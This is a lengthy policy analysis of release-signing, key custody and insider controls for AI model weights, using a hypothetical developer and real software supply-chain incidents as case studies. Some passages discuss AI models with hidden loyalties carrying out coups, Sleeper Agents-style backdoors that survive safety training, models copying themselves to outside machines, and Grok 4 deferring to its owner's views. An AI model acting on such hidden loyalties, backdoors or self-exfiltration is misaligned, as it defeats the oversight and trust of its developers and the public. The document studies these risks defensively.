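| Ordinary staff and contractors | Edit a prompt, or use a model meant for others | Review by a second person | Someone may reach the live system another way |
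| Staff with access to weights | Copy or swap C-4's files | Two-party control | It covers access, not what people do afterwards |
| Administrators of the release gate | Replace the public keys or switch off the check | Dual authorization | Each company chooses which actions it covers |
| Colluding signers | Approve a model they know is dangerous | Rotating duties | Their signatures are still valid |
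| Executives | Replace signers who refuse | A recommendation for controls that reach the chief executive | No company has to follow it |

Thiergart and colleagues also count AI models that might sabotage research or copy themselves to outside machines as a distinct form of insider threat.

Contractors can end up with more access than anyone intended. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a case that came to light in April 2026. A few people at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets software send requests to a model, and used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could reach Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the filters that block dangerous questions about biology.

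Nobody took any weights, and Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. But the route had been open for several weeks before Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip. A release gate wouldn't have helped, because the models were already in service. Naming a permitted audience in the signed approval could have helped only if the servers had checked every request against it.

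### Whom Anthropic's standard left out

In May 2025, when Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 protections against the theft of model weights, it divided insiders into two groups. A "basic" insider has no access to systems that process the weights. A "sophisticated" insider has ongoing access to them or can request temporary access. The labels depend on access rather than skill, so a junior engineer who can request an hour's access to such a system counts as sophisticated.

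Anthropic's standard covers basic insiders and excludes sophisticated ones. An earlier version excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Two-party control applies to people with access to weights, but Anthropic didn't claim its protections would stop them.

Anthropic gave two main reasons for the change. On biological weapons, it worried that large numbers of people might use a model without safeguards, which it thought more likely to result from a trick for bypassing the filters than from theft. It also thought the number of employees who could steal a model was too small to affect the risk much. On automated AI research, its main worries generally didn't depend on stolen weights.

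These reasons make sense if a thief keeps the weights or sells them to one buyer. They are weaker if an angry employee posts the weights online, because many people could then use the model without safeguards. Anthropic may have considered such a leak too unlikely to change the result, but it doesn't mention the possibility in its published explanation.

The definitions also leave unclear whether some people count as insiders. The standard lists "internal employees" among the attackers, but the two definitions depend on access to systems that process weights. Technicians at a cloud company may have physical access to such systems without working for the developer. For a company like Calder that rents servers, whether those technicians count as insiders could matter more than any other detail in the definitions.

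Anthropic completely rewrote its policy in February 2026, according to its public record of changes (Anthropic, 2026). The new policy replaces a fixed list of controls for each future level of ability with a description of what a developer should be able to argue convincingly. In the July 2026 version, Anthropic recommends that once AI can replace a company's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress, even malicious insiders with the highest level of access shouldn't gain much ability to cause a catastrophe. Developers would have to consider the risk of unauthorized changes to models, and would probably need controls or monitoring that restrict everyone, including the chief executive.

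That is a much stronger position than in 2025, but Anthropic presents it as a recommendation for the whole industry and says it can't commit to following it alone. The recommendation could apply before AI progress speeds up, because the threshold can be met if Anthropic expects AI to advance twice as fast as before and automated research is plausibly a major reason.

### Vetting the people with access

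Where a company can't prevent misuse by people with access, it can choose those people more carefully. Thiergart and colleagues assign every job to one of five sensitivity levels, from ordinary corporate access at level 1 to custodians of model weights at level 5. Everyone fills in a detailed background form modelled on the SF-86, which the US government uses for security clearances, and obligations increase with the level.

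| Level | Main obligations and checks |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Non-disclosure agreement, agreement to monitoring, periodic criminal-record checks |
| 3 | Reporting foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
| 4 | Interviews with the employee and with references, notice of travel |
| 5 | Rules for weight custodians, intensive monitoring, restrictions after leaving the company |

Companies would repeat the screening every 18 months at level 1 and every 13 months at level 5. Regular screening is useful because people's circumstances change and an attacker may behave well for years before acting, as one did at the software project XZ Utils. Only people at level 5 could enter the most protected areas without an escort, and at least two of them would have to be present at all times.

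Thiergart and colleagues call this the strongest feasible private version of government clearance, but they doubt it is strong enough. Their standard assumes an opponent comparable to a thousand experts working for years with up to a billion dollars. A private company can use only the records it can legally access. The draft leaves open whether companies will need government help through classified contracts, shared information or new laws.

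Better information would matter because screening can flag far more innocent employees than spies. Suppose two of a company's 1,000 employees secretly work for a foreign state, and the company's screening flags 80% of such people and 5% of everyone else. It would flag about 50 innocent employees along with one or two spies. The company would then have to tell them apart, and it might still have missed a spy.

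The draft also calls for a programme that brings together security staff, lawyers and human resources to look for warning signs. The NIST guidance it reproduces says that a pattern of disgruntled behaviour or conflict with colleagues often precedes some kinds of insider crime. It also warns that using personnel records to look for such signs raises privacy concerns.

A signer who keeps objecting to a launch may look much like a disgruntled employee. If the same executive oversees both the launch and the insider programme, the programme could become a way to remove people who say no. Calder could reduce this risk by requiring the board's consent before anyone investigates or suspends a signer.

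### Administrators and colluding signers

Vetting also can't guarantee that the release gate's administrators will never misuse it. One administrator could replace the signers' public keys on a server without asking them, and two together could bypass dual authorization. That is another reason to have the root signers approve such changes, and a separate team should check the servers for unapproved changes.

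Colluding signers don't need to tamper with anything. If three of Calder's five signers agree to release a dangerous model, the gate will receive three valid signatures. Five signers can form ten groups of three. If Calder added two signers for convenience but still required only three signatures, there would be 35 such groups, and someone looking for accomplices would have more people to approach.

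Rotation, which NIST suggests for pairs of approvers, could make collusion harder. Suppose Calder trained ten signers and drew five at random for each release. If exactly three of the ten were conspirators, all three would be among the five in 21 of the 252 possible draws, or about 8% of the time. Calder would have to keep the same five signers when someone resubmitted a release, because a fresh draw for each of ten attempts would raise the chance of drawing all three conspirators at least once to about 58%.

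Rotation would require ten people who know each model well enough to judge it, and a conspirator might still persuade an honest colleague. It also gives little protection against someone who chooses all ten.

### Leaders and hidden loyalties

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that the leaders of an AI project could deliberately build models that are secretly loyal to them. In the past, anyone trying to seize power needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, who could refuse. If AI systems replaced those people, whoever controlled the systems' loyalties would need far fewer human supporters. In one of the paper's examples, a fleet of military robots passes its security tests and carries out a coup after entering service.

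A model with a hidden loyalty could also pass that loyalty on if a company used the model to help build its successor. The loyalty might persist through several generations before any system reached the armed forces.

The argument depends partly on whether a model could hide such a loyalty during testing. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) gives some reason to think so. Researchers trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training didn't reliably remove this behaviour. A coup would require much more complicated behaviour across many unfamiliar situations, so the experiment supports only one part of the argument.

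Grok 4 is a much milder example of a model deferring to its owner. When asked for its opinion, it sometimes searched for Musk's views before answering, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). In a statement Willison quotes, xAI said the model identified xAI as its maker and looked for the company's or Musk's views to match them. If that is right, nobody had to plan this deference. It was also easy to discover, while a deliberately hidden loyalty would be far harder to find. xAI said it had changed the prompt to stop the behavior.

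The other main uncertainty is whether a leader could carry out such a plan without many employees noticing. Today, training a large model involves many people. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect this protection to weaken as AI takes over more of the research, because a leader could give the work to AI systems that follow orders.

Release signing would do little by itself to stop this. A version of C-4 with a hidden loyalty could pass its evaluation, and honest signers would then approve it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose that AI projects set and enforce rules against misuse, check models for hidden loyalties, and share their most advanced systems with several independent groups so that no small group has sole access. They also want governments to oversee these projects more closely and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier.

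Signatures could support the checks for hidden loyalties. If each training step had a signed record, auditors could compare the records with the data and computing time that Calder actually used, and look for unrecorded steps. They could then use the final manifest to confirm that the model in service was the one they had examined. In a related plan, Anthropic aims to keep central logs of all its critical AI development work and use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by insiders, or for training that conflicts with its published principles for its models. Such logs would be a better check on leaders if someone outside their control kept a copy.

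### Can a company's own quorum bind its leaders?

Many people would object that a quorum of employees can't restrain the person who employs them. Calder's chief executive could dismiss a signer who refused to sign, appoint a friend as a signer, or order the administrators to remove the gate. The quorum would then restrain junior staff but not the people with the most power.

Current rules give the objection some support. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision on whether the company has assessed its risks adequately. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company, learn of the decision afterwards. The decision needs approval from these two bodies only when the company relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risks from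 other developers.

The objection is largely right about a determined chief executive who has the board's support. But most pressure on signers is probably less extreme. An executive who would pressure someone in a meeting may be unwilling to dismiss three senior people in front of the whole company. A quorum forces the executive to either persuade the signers or remove them openly.

Outside signers would make removal harder, but the rule has to require more signatures than employees alone can provide. If two of Calder's five signers worked elsewhere and the rule required three signatures, the three employees could still approve a release without them. Requiring four would mean that at least one outsider had to agree. Outsiders would also need some control over the servers or decryption keys. Otherwise, the chief executive could have the gate removed and ignore their refusal.

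Public logs can make it harder to replace signers quietly. Calder could log every change to its list of signers and have its servers wait 30 days before accepting a new signer's key, as many servers do with a new root key for the domain name system. If the chief executive dismissed three signers, their replacements couldn't approve anything during that period, and the board would have time to ask about the dismissals. Someone other than the chief executive would have to control the waiting period, and a dismissal could still look like part of an ordinary reorganization.

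So it's important that employees can explain what happened. Anthropic lets staff report possible breaches of its policy anonymously and promises to protect them from retaliation. They can choose between at least two recipients, and a board member must be among the recipients of any report about the Responsible Scaling Officer. The policy has no such rule for reports about the chief executive. Non-disparagement agreements can't stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly. In March 2026, Anthropic announced more ways to raise problems, including a way to ask informal questions for people who aren't sure that anyone has broken a rule.

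Such protections work best when many people know enough to report a problem. Anthropic commits to showing its full risk reports to at least 200 employees, though a leader with a secret plan would presumably leave the plan out. If each person who knew of a plan had an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be about 14% with three people involved and about 92% with fifty. These figures are only a rough guide because real employees influence one another, but they show how much protection a company could lose if AI systems took over the work of those fifty people.

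## What past attacks on software releases show

In most of the well-documented attacks on software releases, an outsider first obtained an insider's access. Some took over an employee's account or a build server, and one spent more than two years earning a project's trust. There seems to be no public case of an attacker getting tampered weights through a large AI developer's release process, so the evidence has to come from ordinary software. The cases below differ mainly in which part of the process failed.

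### Malware in SolarWinds' build system

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that large organizations use to monitor their networks. Intruders were inside SolarWinds' systems by September 2019. According to the security company CrowdStrike, they planted malware on the machines that built Orion. The malware swapped a tampered source file into each build and then put the original back, so programmers who looked at the stored source code saw nothing wrong. SolarWinds then signed the finished update with its genuine key.

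Customers could download the update starting in March 2020, and SolarWinds later estimated that fewer than 18,000 of them had installed it. The US government blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service, which picked out a much smaller group for further spying. In February 2021 the White House said that group consisted of nine federal agencies and about 100 companies.

FireEye, a security company, discovered the attack in December 2020, almost nine months after the first malicious update. It was investigating the theft of its own hacking tools and traced the break-in to Orion. The intruders had removed their malware from the build machines in June, so an inspection of those machines in the autumn might have found nothing.

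The malicious update passed every signature check because SolarWinds itself had signed it. A short trial before installation would not have helped much either, because the malware waited up to two weeks before contacting its operators.

SolarWinds replaced its signing certificate and redesigned its build process. It now builds each release in several separate environments and compares the results, so an intruder would have to make the same change in all of them.

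At Calder, the closest equivalent is the software that converts and compresses a finished checkpoint. Comparing hashes would reveal tampering that happened after the evaluation, but not before it. If the tampering came before, evaluators could miss a behaviour that appeared only on particular inputs, much as SolarWinds' customers missed malware that waited two weeks before acting.

### The XZ Utils maintainer

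XZ Utils is a set of compression tools included in nearly every version of Linux. A single volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it for years. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him useful fixes. Other accounts, which may have belonged to the same person or group, complained that the project was moving too slowly and pressed Collin to accept help. By 2023 Jia Tan was publishing releases.

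In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version of XZ Utils with a backdoor that let the holder of a particular private key run commands on affected computers. Most of the backdoor was hidden in what looked like test data. The script that activated it was in the release archive but not in the public source code, where other programmers would have been more likely to read it. Jia Tan signed the archive with their own key.

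Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who also works on a database program, discovered the backdoor about five weeks later. He wrote in his public report of 29 March that he had investigated because remote logins on a test system were using too much processor time and taking about half a second longer than usual.

By then only test versions and a few fast-moving versions of Linux had included the release. Nobody knows how many computers installed it, and no victim has come forward. Linux distributors went back to older releases, and Collin published a cleaned-up one in May. If Freund had ignored the delay, the backdoor would probably have reached the stable versions of Linux that run much of the internet.

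The signature correctly showed that Jia Tan had made the release, but nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan is. It proved only that the file came from an account with a good record. Calder can at least check that its signers are real people.

Requiring Collin to sign as well might not have helped. He had handed over work because he had little time for it, so he might well have approved an archive from a colleague he trusted. A second signer is most useful if they have time to check the release and a reason to look for faults.

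### Microsoft's stolen signing key

In 2023 a hacking group that Microsoft links to China used a stolen Microsoft key to sign false login tokens, which let it read other people's email without their passwords. Although the key signed logins rather than software, a company could make the same mistakes with a release key.

The most authoritative account of the attack is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel of officials and industry experts. The attackers got into the email of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, and had access for at least six weeks. They took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

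The State Department noticed the theft on 15 June 2023 and told Microsoft the next day. Its analysts had written an alert that relied on detailed mail logs, which Microsoft at the time provided only with its more expensive licences. A customer without those logs would probably have seen nothing unusual.

The Board called the intrusion "preventable" and said it "should never have occurred". Several of its findings apply directly to release keys:

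- Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and should have retired it before 2023. Staff replaced such keys by hand, and they stopped in 2021 after a replacement caused a major outage. No system warned anyone that the key was getting old.
- The key was meant only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's checks let it sign tokens for business and government accounts too.
- Microsoft couldn't establish how or when the group had obtained the key. In September 2023 it published a theory that the key had leaked through a file saved after a software crash. It later found that it had no such file containing the key, but didn't correct its account until March 2024.

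Microsoft has since moved these keys into HSMs, which replace them automatically, and has made more of its logs available at no extra cost.

The outage may be the most useful detail for Calder. Microsoft's staff knew keys needed replacing, but replacing them had taken a service offline, so they put it off. A company that practises key replacement on a few servers every month is less likely to be afraid of doing it everywhere. The Update Framework's separate roles would guard against Microsoft's other mistake, accepting a key meant for a different job.

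### The key that LiteLLM didn't revoke

LiteLLM is an open-source tool that lets programs send requests to many companies' AI models. Attackers compromised its releases twice in 2026. The malicious versions published in March were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI, the Python package registry, quarantined them, according to Dholakia and Jaff's *Security Townhall Updates*.

The company then strengthened its release process. Dholakia writes in *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* that it moved testing and release into separate code repositories, stopped using long-lived credentials to publish on PyPI, and began signing its container images, which package the tool with everything it needs to run.

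These measures didn't prevent the second attack, in October. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces it to a mistake on 27 May, when someone at the company published a configuration file containing the master key to an internal system for running AI agents. Staff soon noticed, removed the file and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key.

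On 10 October an attacker used it to enter the agent system. There they found an access token belonging to the owner of the company's GitHub account, which gave them control of all the company's code. They used that access to steal two engineers' tokens.

LiteLLM had a two-person rule for releases. An authorized engineer had to start each one, and a special account tied to a physical device in the office had to approve it. The week of the attack, the company had relaxed the rule to release fixes more often, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker started a release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

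Wang points out that the attacker could have switched the rule off, because they had the owner's access. They had already used the owner's token to override the restrictions when they couldn't get approval for a change to the release system. Wang thinks they used two identities for the release itself to avoid drawing attention.

The malicious version reached PyPI at about 11:40 UTC on 21 October. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) gives a timeline of what followed:

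| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:46 | Container images with the malware appear |
| 11:53 | The attacker begins deleting records of the release |
| 12:06 | A researcher at the security company Upwind reports the attack |
| 13:23 | PyPI quarantines the package |
| 14:20 | LiteLLM finishes removing or replacing the container images |

Wang says the company learned of the release shortly before 13:00. Removing the images took longer because staff had to wake the people with access to them.

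*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) cites an estimate from the security company Wiz that the package was downloaded about 49,000 times. If the downloads came at a steady rate, about three-quarters of them happened after the researcher's report. The number of people affected could be much lower, since automated systems often download the same package repeatedly.

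The malware collected passwords and access keys. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud accounts to see which AI models they gave access to. When Martin's article appeared on 26 October, no organization had publicly confirmed a break-in through the package.

LiteLLM removed all but one member from its GitHub organization and began revoking all its tokens. It also replaced the key that signed its container images, and in November it switched to keyless signing. Keyless signing probably wouldn't have prevented the October attack, because the company's own pipeline signed the malicious version. The attacker only needed to control what went into the pipeline and who appeared to approve it.

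If one account owner can turn off the two-person rule, that owner can approve a release alone, so Calder's servers should count the signatures themselves. Calder should also not relax the rule in a busy week, when an unexpected release is hardest to spot.

### Swapped files at OVHcloud

Two days before the LiteLLM release, someone replaced the download files for a command-line tool from OVHcloud, a French cloud company. Customers use the tool to manage their cloud services. Markovic (2026), in *Info-stealing malware slipped into OVHcloud CLI releases on GitHub*, reports that the attacker used a developer's GitHub account to alter five existing versions. The new files searched users' disks for passwords and keys.

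The attacker didn't touch the source code or the build system, so OVHcloud's automated tests had nothing to detect. Analysts at OpenSourceMalware say someone else had controlled the developer's account for about seven months, but they only infer that the earlier break-in led to this one.

The altered OVHcloud CLI files were available for 94 minutes. *OVHcloud CLI Supply Chain Compromise* (Bisi, 2026) says the person who caught the change had recorded the correct hash in an automated system, which could then detect the altered file. If the hash had only been published beside the download, the attacker might have replaced it too.

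*OVHCloud repository hacked* (Targett, 2026) quotes the customer explaining that he posted about it publicly because the project had no private channel for reporting security problems. He also noticed that the account that uploaded the files wasn't among the project's listed contributors.

OVHcloud's chief executive, Octave Klaba, blamed the company's failure to turn on a GitHub setting that prevents anyone from changing a release after publication. OVHcloud has now turned it on and published a clean version. Targett argues that the company should also have allowed releases only from a locked-down build system that needs approval before it publishes. That would be the stronger fix, because the setting protects old versions but doesn't stop someone with a hijacked account from publishing a new one.

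In the statements Markovic reports, Klaba doesn't say how many people downloaded the files, but a similar attack gives some idea of the possible scale. In May 2026 someone used a contributor's account to replace two files in a release of Cemu, a program for playing console games on a computer. Datadog Security Labs counted almost 22,000 downloads of the replacements. An automated account had uploaded every file in the project's releases since November 2022, so a simple alert for uploads from any other account would have exposed the swap at once.

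OVHcloud deleted the malicious files before outside analysts could save copies, so OpenSourceMalware couldn't study them. If Calder found an altered C-4 on a server, it should take the model out of service but keep the files somewhere isolated. Investigators may need them to work out what the attacker changed.

### OpenAI's signing certificates

In May 2026 attackers inserted malware into more than 170 packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript, and two on PyPI. The affected packages included one from the AI developer Mistral and a group from TanStack, a set of tools for building websites. Programmers at many companies install such packages without dealing with the people who make them.

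Malware infected two OpenAI employees' computers. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) says the malware got into a limited number of internal code repositories that those employees could access and stole a small amount of credential material. The repositories contained the certificates OpenAI uses to sign its apps for Macs, iPhones and Windows computers.

OpenAI reported finding no evidence that the attackers had:

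- accessed user data
- compromised its production systems or intellectual property
- altered its software
- signed any malicious software with its certificates.

OpenAI also said that customers' passwords and API keys were unaffected. It hired an outside firm to help investigate, but the published findings are OpenAI's own.

The statement doesn't specify which credentials the attackers copied. The Record reported that the attack "corrupted the signing keys", while OpenAI says it replaced the certificates as a precaution. If the private keys were in the repositories, as OpenAI's response suggests, it was sensible to assume that the attackers had them. Keys kept in an HSM could not have been copied from a repository.

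Replacing the certificates was slow because people were using the apps. Revoking the old certificate immediately could have made Macs block new downloads and first launches of genuine OpenAI apps, so the company gave Mac users until 12 June, about a month, to update.

Apple's approval process, called notarization, reduced the risk of leaving the certificate valid for that long. Macs also check for this approval before they open a downloaded app. OpenAI arranged to block new notarizations under the old certificate, so a user would have had to override a warning to open a fake app. It also checked past notarizations for apps it hadn't made and found none. Apple's records therefore worked much like a transparency log, because they gave OpenAI a list of signed apps and the thieves couldn't edit that list.

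OpenAI had already begun protecting its staff after an earlier attack through a package called Axios. One measure made computers refuse packages published too recently, which gives other people time to discover malware. The two infected computers hadn't received the new settings. A company that signs releases has to protect every machine from which someone can reach the keys, because an attacker can use any machine that the new protections haven't reached.

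The certificates were for signing apps, and OpenAI doesn't mention keys for signing model weights. The incident still shows that an AI company's signing keys can be exposed through software unrelated to AI.

### How models differ from software

Outsiders found or first reported the attack in every case except OpenAI's. OpenAI doesn't say how it discovered the malware. Most of these outsiders had the skills to investigate and either a copy of the software or logs of its activity. Customers of a hosted model have neither the weights nor the server's logs, so if they notice strange answers, they can't easily tell whether someone tampered with the model or it made a mistake.

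Even people who have a model's weights can't read them as they would source code. Freund traced an odd delay to a particular library and then to the script that had installed the backdoor. In C-4, a harmful change might be spread across millions of numbers that mean nothing individually. Researchers can test the model's behaviour and study its internal workings, but they can't reliably show that it contains no backdoor.

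The remedy SolarWinds adopted is also mostly unavailable for training. A software company can often rebuild a program in hours, but retraining C-4 would take months and thousands of chips, and the result would probably differ even with the same data. Chips working in parallel can add numbers in a different order from one run to the next, which changes the rounding, and small differences grow over a long run. Calder could therefore learn very little from a mismatch.

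One advantage of hosted models is that their operator can switch them off, as Calder could with C-4. LiteLLM's users had to find and clean tens of thousands of downloads.

The cases include only attacks that someone found, so they may also make attacks look easier to discover than they are. Freund was lucky that the attack caused a half-second delay, and an attacker who studied his report would try to avoid causing one.

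### Which controls would have worked

The table compares the six cases with five controls. The post-mortems provide the facts, but the ratings are inferences about what would probably have happened with each control working alone. They assume the following:

- **Quorum:** Three people sign each release on separate hardware devices, and the machines that receive it count the signatures.
- **Guarded key:** The signing key never leaves an HSM.
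- **Log:** Every genuine signature goes into a public log, and the developer looks for signatures or files that don't match it.
- **Reproducible build:** Outsiders rebuild the program from its published source code and compare the files.
- **Check at loading:** The receiving machine rejects anything without a valid signature from the right key.

| Case | Quorum | Guarded key | Log | Reproducible build | Check at loading |
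|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds | Missed | Missed | Missed | Revealed | Missed |
| XZ Utils | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Microsoft | Stopped, in theory | Stopped | Revealed | Missed | Stopped for business accounts |
| LiteLLM | Stopped | Missed | Revealed | Revealed | Missed |
| OVHcloud | Stopped | Missed | Revealed | Revealed | Stopped |
| OpenAI (if someone had misused the keys) | Stopped | Stopped | Revealed | Missed | Stopped on Macs |

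A quorum of signers would have helped most against stolen accounts and keys. It would have been impractical at Microsoft because people can't approve every login. It would also have failed at LiteLLM if the signers had been as easy to impersonate as the two engineers, or if they had approved whatever appeared on their screens, as Bybit's signers did. At SolarWinds, honest signers would have had no reason to refuse an update that looked routine.

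The result in the XZ row depends on what people rebuild from. Linux distributors usually worked from the release archive, which already contained the activating script, so their rebuilds would have matched. Comparing the archive with the public source code would have revealed the extra script, though someone would still have had to recognize it as malicious.

The OVHcloud attack would have been the easiest to prevent. If OVHcloud's tool had accepted only files signed with a key that the hijacked account couldn't use, the swap would have failed. The same check would have let LiteLLM's malicious version through if it had accepted the pipeline's signature, because the pipeline itself signed that version.

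SolarWinds is the most worrying case for Calder, because the only control that would have exposed the attack is one Calder can't apply to training. The nearest substitute is a signed record of each step, as in Atlas, plus spot checks that repeat short stretches of the work. An intruder could still tamper with a stretch that nobody repeats, or with the data before training begins.

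## Who could hold the keys: companies, auditors and governments

So far, Calder has chosen all its own signers. It could also give keys to people it can't dismiss, such as an outside auditor or a government official. That would make it harder for a chief executive to push a release through. But it would also give outsiders power over the company's products, including the power to delay a safety fix.

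The quorum rule determines how much power outsiders get. An auditor with two of the five keys can block a release alone under a 4-of-5 rule, but not under a 3-of-5 rule. Calder could also require signatures from separate groups, such as any three employees and one of two auditors.

### Managers and directors

Managers know the model best and can approve an urgent fix at any hour. They also answer for the company's decisions, which is the best argument for leaving all the keys with them. But they usually gain the most from a launch, and a chief executive can replace employees who refuse to sign.

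Directors are better placed to refuse because they can dismiss the chief executive. In September 2024 OpenAI gave a committee of its board the authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. The committee's authority comes from company rules, not from a signing key. If Calder had a similar committee, the company could give it a key that the release gate required for every release.

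Holding a key wouldn't make the directors independent, though. They get most of their information from managers, and they can lose their seats. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and within five days the company had agreed to reinstate him and replace most of the directors who had removed him. That dispute wasn't about approving a particular model, so it is only indirect evidence. But if the new board had inherited release keys, it could have used them to sign any model.

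### Auditors with a key

An outside auditor doesn't depend on the company for a career and can gain experience across several developers. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) considers having private auditors, called independent verification organizations, vet models before release. The government would license these auditors, and AI companies would pay them.

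The main weakness of private auditors is that AI companies would be paying them. As Sexton points out, an auditor who depends on those companies for income could become a rubber stamp. Lawmakers could reduce that risk by having a regulator assign the auditors and collect their fees. Private auditors would also have a harder time than a government agency getting access to classified information about threats.

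The FRONTIER Act, a bill that two members of the US House of Representatives introduced in July 2026, would require such auditors to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, even during development, but the auditors would not hold a key. Sexton objects that the bill doesn't require anyone to decide whether to block a model before it reaches the public. If a release required an auditor's key, it would have to wait for that decision.

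The auditor would also need enough access to make the decision properly. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes that the EU's code of practice for AI developers calls for "appropriate access" for outside evaluators but doesn't define it. An auditor who saw only Calder's own report would have to rely on it, much as Bybit's signers relied on what a web page showed them when they gave their approval.

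### A government key and the nuclear precedent

A government can overrule a chief executive, has access to secret intelligence and, in a democracy, answers to voters. Those are strong reasons to give it a key if a model could help someone attack a power grid. Nuclear weapons are the most obvious precedent for government control.

In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered locks called permissive action links for US nuclear weapons in Europe. A crew can't arm a locked weapon without the right code. The locks protect against a rogue officer or an ally that seizes the weapons on its territory. A separate two-person rule bars anyone from being alone with a weapon and requires each person to know enough to notice if the other does something wrong.

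A permissive action link is part of the weapon, and later versions can disable the weapon after too many wrong codes. C-4's signature cannot disable a stolen copy of a model. The closer equivalent for AI is a key server that withholds the decryption key for encrypted weights.

US nuclear controls do not restrain the president, who can order a strike without anyone else's approval. The two-person rule applies only to the people who carry out the order. A government-held key for AI models could have the same gap, with several officials checking that an instruction is genuine but none entitled to question it.

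Operators of such locks may also want to make them easier to open. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote in 2004 that the US Air Force had for years kept the unlocking code for its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros because it worried more about delay than about misuse. The Air Force later denied ever using that code. Whichever account is right, an AI company under pressure to restore a service would also be tempted to make its locks easier to open.

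### Sharing keys between countries

Governments have shared control of weapons before. From 1959 to 1963, Britain hosted American Thor missiles under a dual-key arrangement. A British officer's key started the launch and an American officer's key armed the warhead, so either country could block a nuclear strike. This worked between close allies, with American staff on site to guard the warheads.

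Several governments might share a release key so that no single one could approve a dangerous model or withdraw a useful one. That would address RUSI's worry that allied countries can lose an American model overnight. But they could deadlock. If a release needed approval from all five governments in a group, and each independently approved 90% of releases, only 59% (0.9⁵) would go ahead. Rival governments would also be reluctant to show each other their most capable models, and any of them could build another model outside the arrangement.

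The officers who help unlock the internet's root key are a more encouraging example. ICANN picks them from many countries so that no one government supplies them all. National control of the root has also loosened since October 2016, when ICANN stopped needing the US Commerce Department's approval to change the root data.

But the root officers only confirm that everyone followed the procedure, and don't judge whether an internet domain is good for the world. International signers could similarly confirm that the required tests for C-4 were done and that the hashes matched. Asking them whether C-4 was safe enough to release would bring back the disagreements between their governments.

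Choosing signers from several countries makes coercion harder. If three of five signers must approve a release and no country has power over more than two of them, no government can force an approval or block a release through the signers alone. A government can still pressure the company itself or whoever owns the servers.

### Splitting the model

Another way to share control is to divide the weights so that nobody can run the model alone. Secure multi-party computation does this by splitting each weight between the parties. Suppose a weight of 7 is split into 12 and −5, and the input is 3. One party computes 12 × 3 = 36 and the other computes −5 × 3 = −15. Adding their results gives 21, the same as 7 × 3, though neither party has seen the 7.

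Many models then replace negative numbers with zero at certain points, which should leave 21 unchanged. But if each party does this to its own number, they get 36 and 0, which add up to 36 instead of 21. They have to exchange messages to compute this step together, and a large model contains a huge number of such steps.

In *Scaling Shared Model Governance via Model Splitting*, Martic, Leike and colleagues (2018) judged methods of this kind too slow for training large networks and proposed a simpler one, in which each party holds part of the model unencrypted. For C-4, one company might hold the first half of the layers (the successive stages that process a request) and another the second half. Every request would have to pass through both companies, so either could stop the service.

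The risk is that one party trains a replacement for the part it lacks. Martic and colleagues tested how much training that takes, using image-recognition models and programs that play video games. The type and position of the missing weights affected the difficulty more than their number did. The missing part of a game-playing program was also harder to replace, because the attacker lacked recordings of the original program's play. They concluded that splitting might be feasible in some settings where training is very expensive. Their models were tiny by today's standards, so the results are weak evidence of how hard it would be to complete half of C-4.

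In 2025, researchers at Pluralis, a company that develops ways to train models across many owners' computers, proposed continually changing each party's piece of the model. For example, one party might double the numbers it sends while the next halves them on arrival, which leaves the model's answers the same. Pieces stolen at different times then don't fit together. In tests on models with about a billion parameters or fewer, repairing a mismatched set took at least 60% as much training data as training a new model from scratch. That would deter a thief without much computing power, but perhaps not a state.

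Splitting the model gives each holder a veto over both its release and every answer it produces. It also makes the service less reliable. If each of three holders is offline for 0.1% of the time, at different moments, users lose about 26 hours of service a year, compared with 9 with a single holder. Splitting also doesn't remove copies made earlier, so the parties would need to divide the model during training or trust the developer to delete the original.

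### Chips that need a licence

Chipmakers could put the control in hardware instead. James Petrie's 2024 design for "offline licensing" would disable an AI chip that had no valid licence from a regulator. In outline, it works like this:

1. The regulator signs a licence that names one chip and a fixed amount of computing.
2. The chip checks the signature with a public key in its firmware, and checks that nobody has used the licence before.
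3. The chip counts down as it works and stops when the allowance runs out.

Petrie argued that some existing chips could support this through a firmware update within about a year. He said that without hardware changes, someone with physical access could defeat it. Such attacks might need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat on thousands of chips.

A licence of this kind limits how much a chip computes but not which model it runs, so it is better suited to controlling training than release. A model that took thousands of chips to train can run on far fewer. C-4's 900 gigabytes would fit in the memory of about a dozen chips with 80 gigabytes each, though with little memory left for computation. Controlling releases would also require the chip to check the model's manifest. The regulator's signing key would then be a very valuable target for attackers, because whoever held it could decide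 what every licensed chip was allowed to run.

### What the law requires now

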